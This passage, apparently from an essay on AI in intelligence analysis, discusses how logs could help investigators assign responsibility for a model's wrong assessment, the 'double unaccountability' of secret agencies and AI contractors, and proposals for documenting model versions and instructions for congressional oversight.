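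An agency can learn from a model's mistake in ways it can't from a person's. Investigators with a good log can rerun the case. Once the developer has corrected the fault, the correction reaches every copy, whereas an agency has to train its analysts one by one. But the correction may introduce new faults, and it doesn't compensate anyone the mistake harmed.

Responsibility for a wrong assessment is harder to settle. Suppose a system wrongly gives a 70 per cent chance that one country will invade another, and a president sends troops. The developer had recently updated the model, an agency official had instructed it to trust exile groups, and an analyst had approved the warning without reading the reports. The developer can blame the agency's instruction, the agency can blame the developer's update, and the analyst can say that both had assured everyone the system was reliable. After the Minab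 strike, Palantir similarly said that it was not responsible for the data in its software.

Deeks calls the result "double unaccountability". Secrecy already makes it hard to find out who made a mistake. After a drone strike, for example, outsiders may not know whether the CIA or the military carried it out. AI adds developers, data suppliers and contractors to the list of those who might be responsible, and the public can't use freedom of information law to obtain a contractor's records. Deeks mentions that Volvo has accepted responsibility in advance for accidents caused by its self-driving cars. A president or agency head could do the same for an AI system by signing for its use. That would at least give Congress someone to question, though the person might know very little about the system.

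Human accountability is a low standard. The Iraq inquiries described the errors of 2002 in detail, yet Bush awarded George Tenet, who led the CIA at the time, the Presidential Medal of Freedom in December 2004. Collins lost his job in 2025 over a judgment that nobody had shown to be wrong. In these two cases, reward and punishment depended more on a president's approval than on accuracy. The strength of the objection that a model can't be punished depends on how often punishing people has improved their intelligence work.

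Logs could improve on this. In the invasion example, investigators might find that the previous model version gives 66 per cent and the current version, without the instruction, gives 35. The instruction would then be the main cause, and the log would show who wrote it. No comparable experiment could establish how much a senior official's remark had influenced an analyst. Investigators would still have to judge whether the person who wrote the instruction should have known better, because a reasonable instruction can turn out badly.

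They would also need to get the log. The developer would own part of the evidence, including the training data, and might by then be in court against the government. The agency would hold the rest and could keep it secret. In July 2026, to support Trump's claim that China had interfered in the 2020 election, the White House released a three-page CIA note on Chinese intentions. Curlee says it had no date, serial number, authoring office or description of its sources. She wants Congress to require at least a date and an originating office on any intelligence document the government publishes. For a document written with AI, the equivalent would include the model version and the standing instructions, in a copy that the oversight committees could obtain without the agency's permission.
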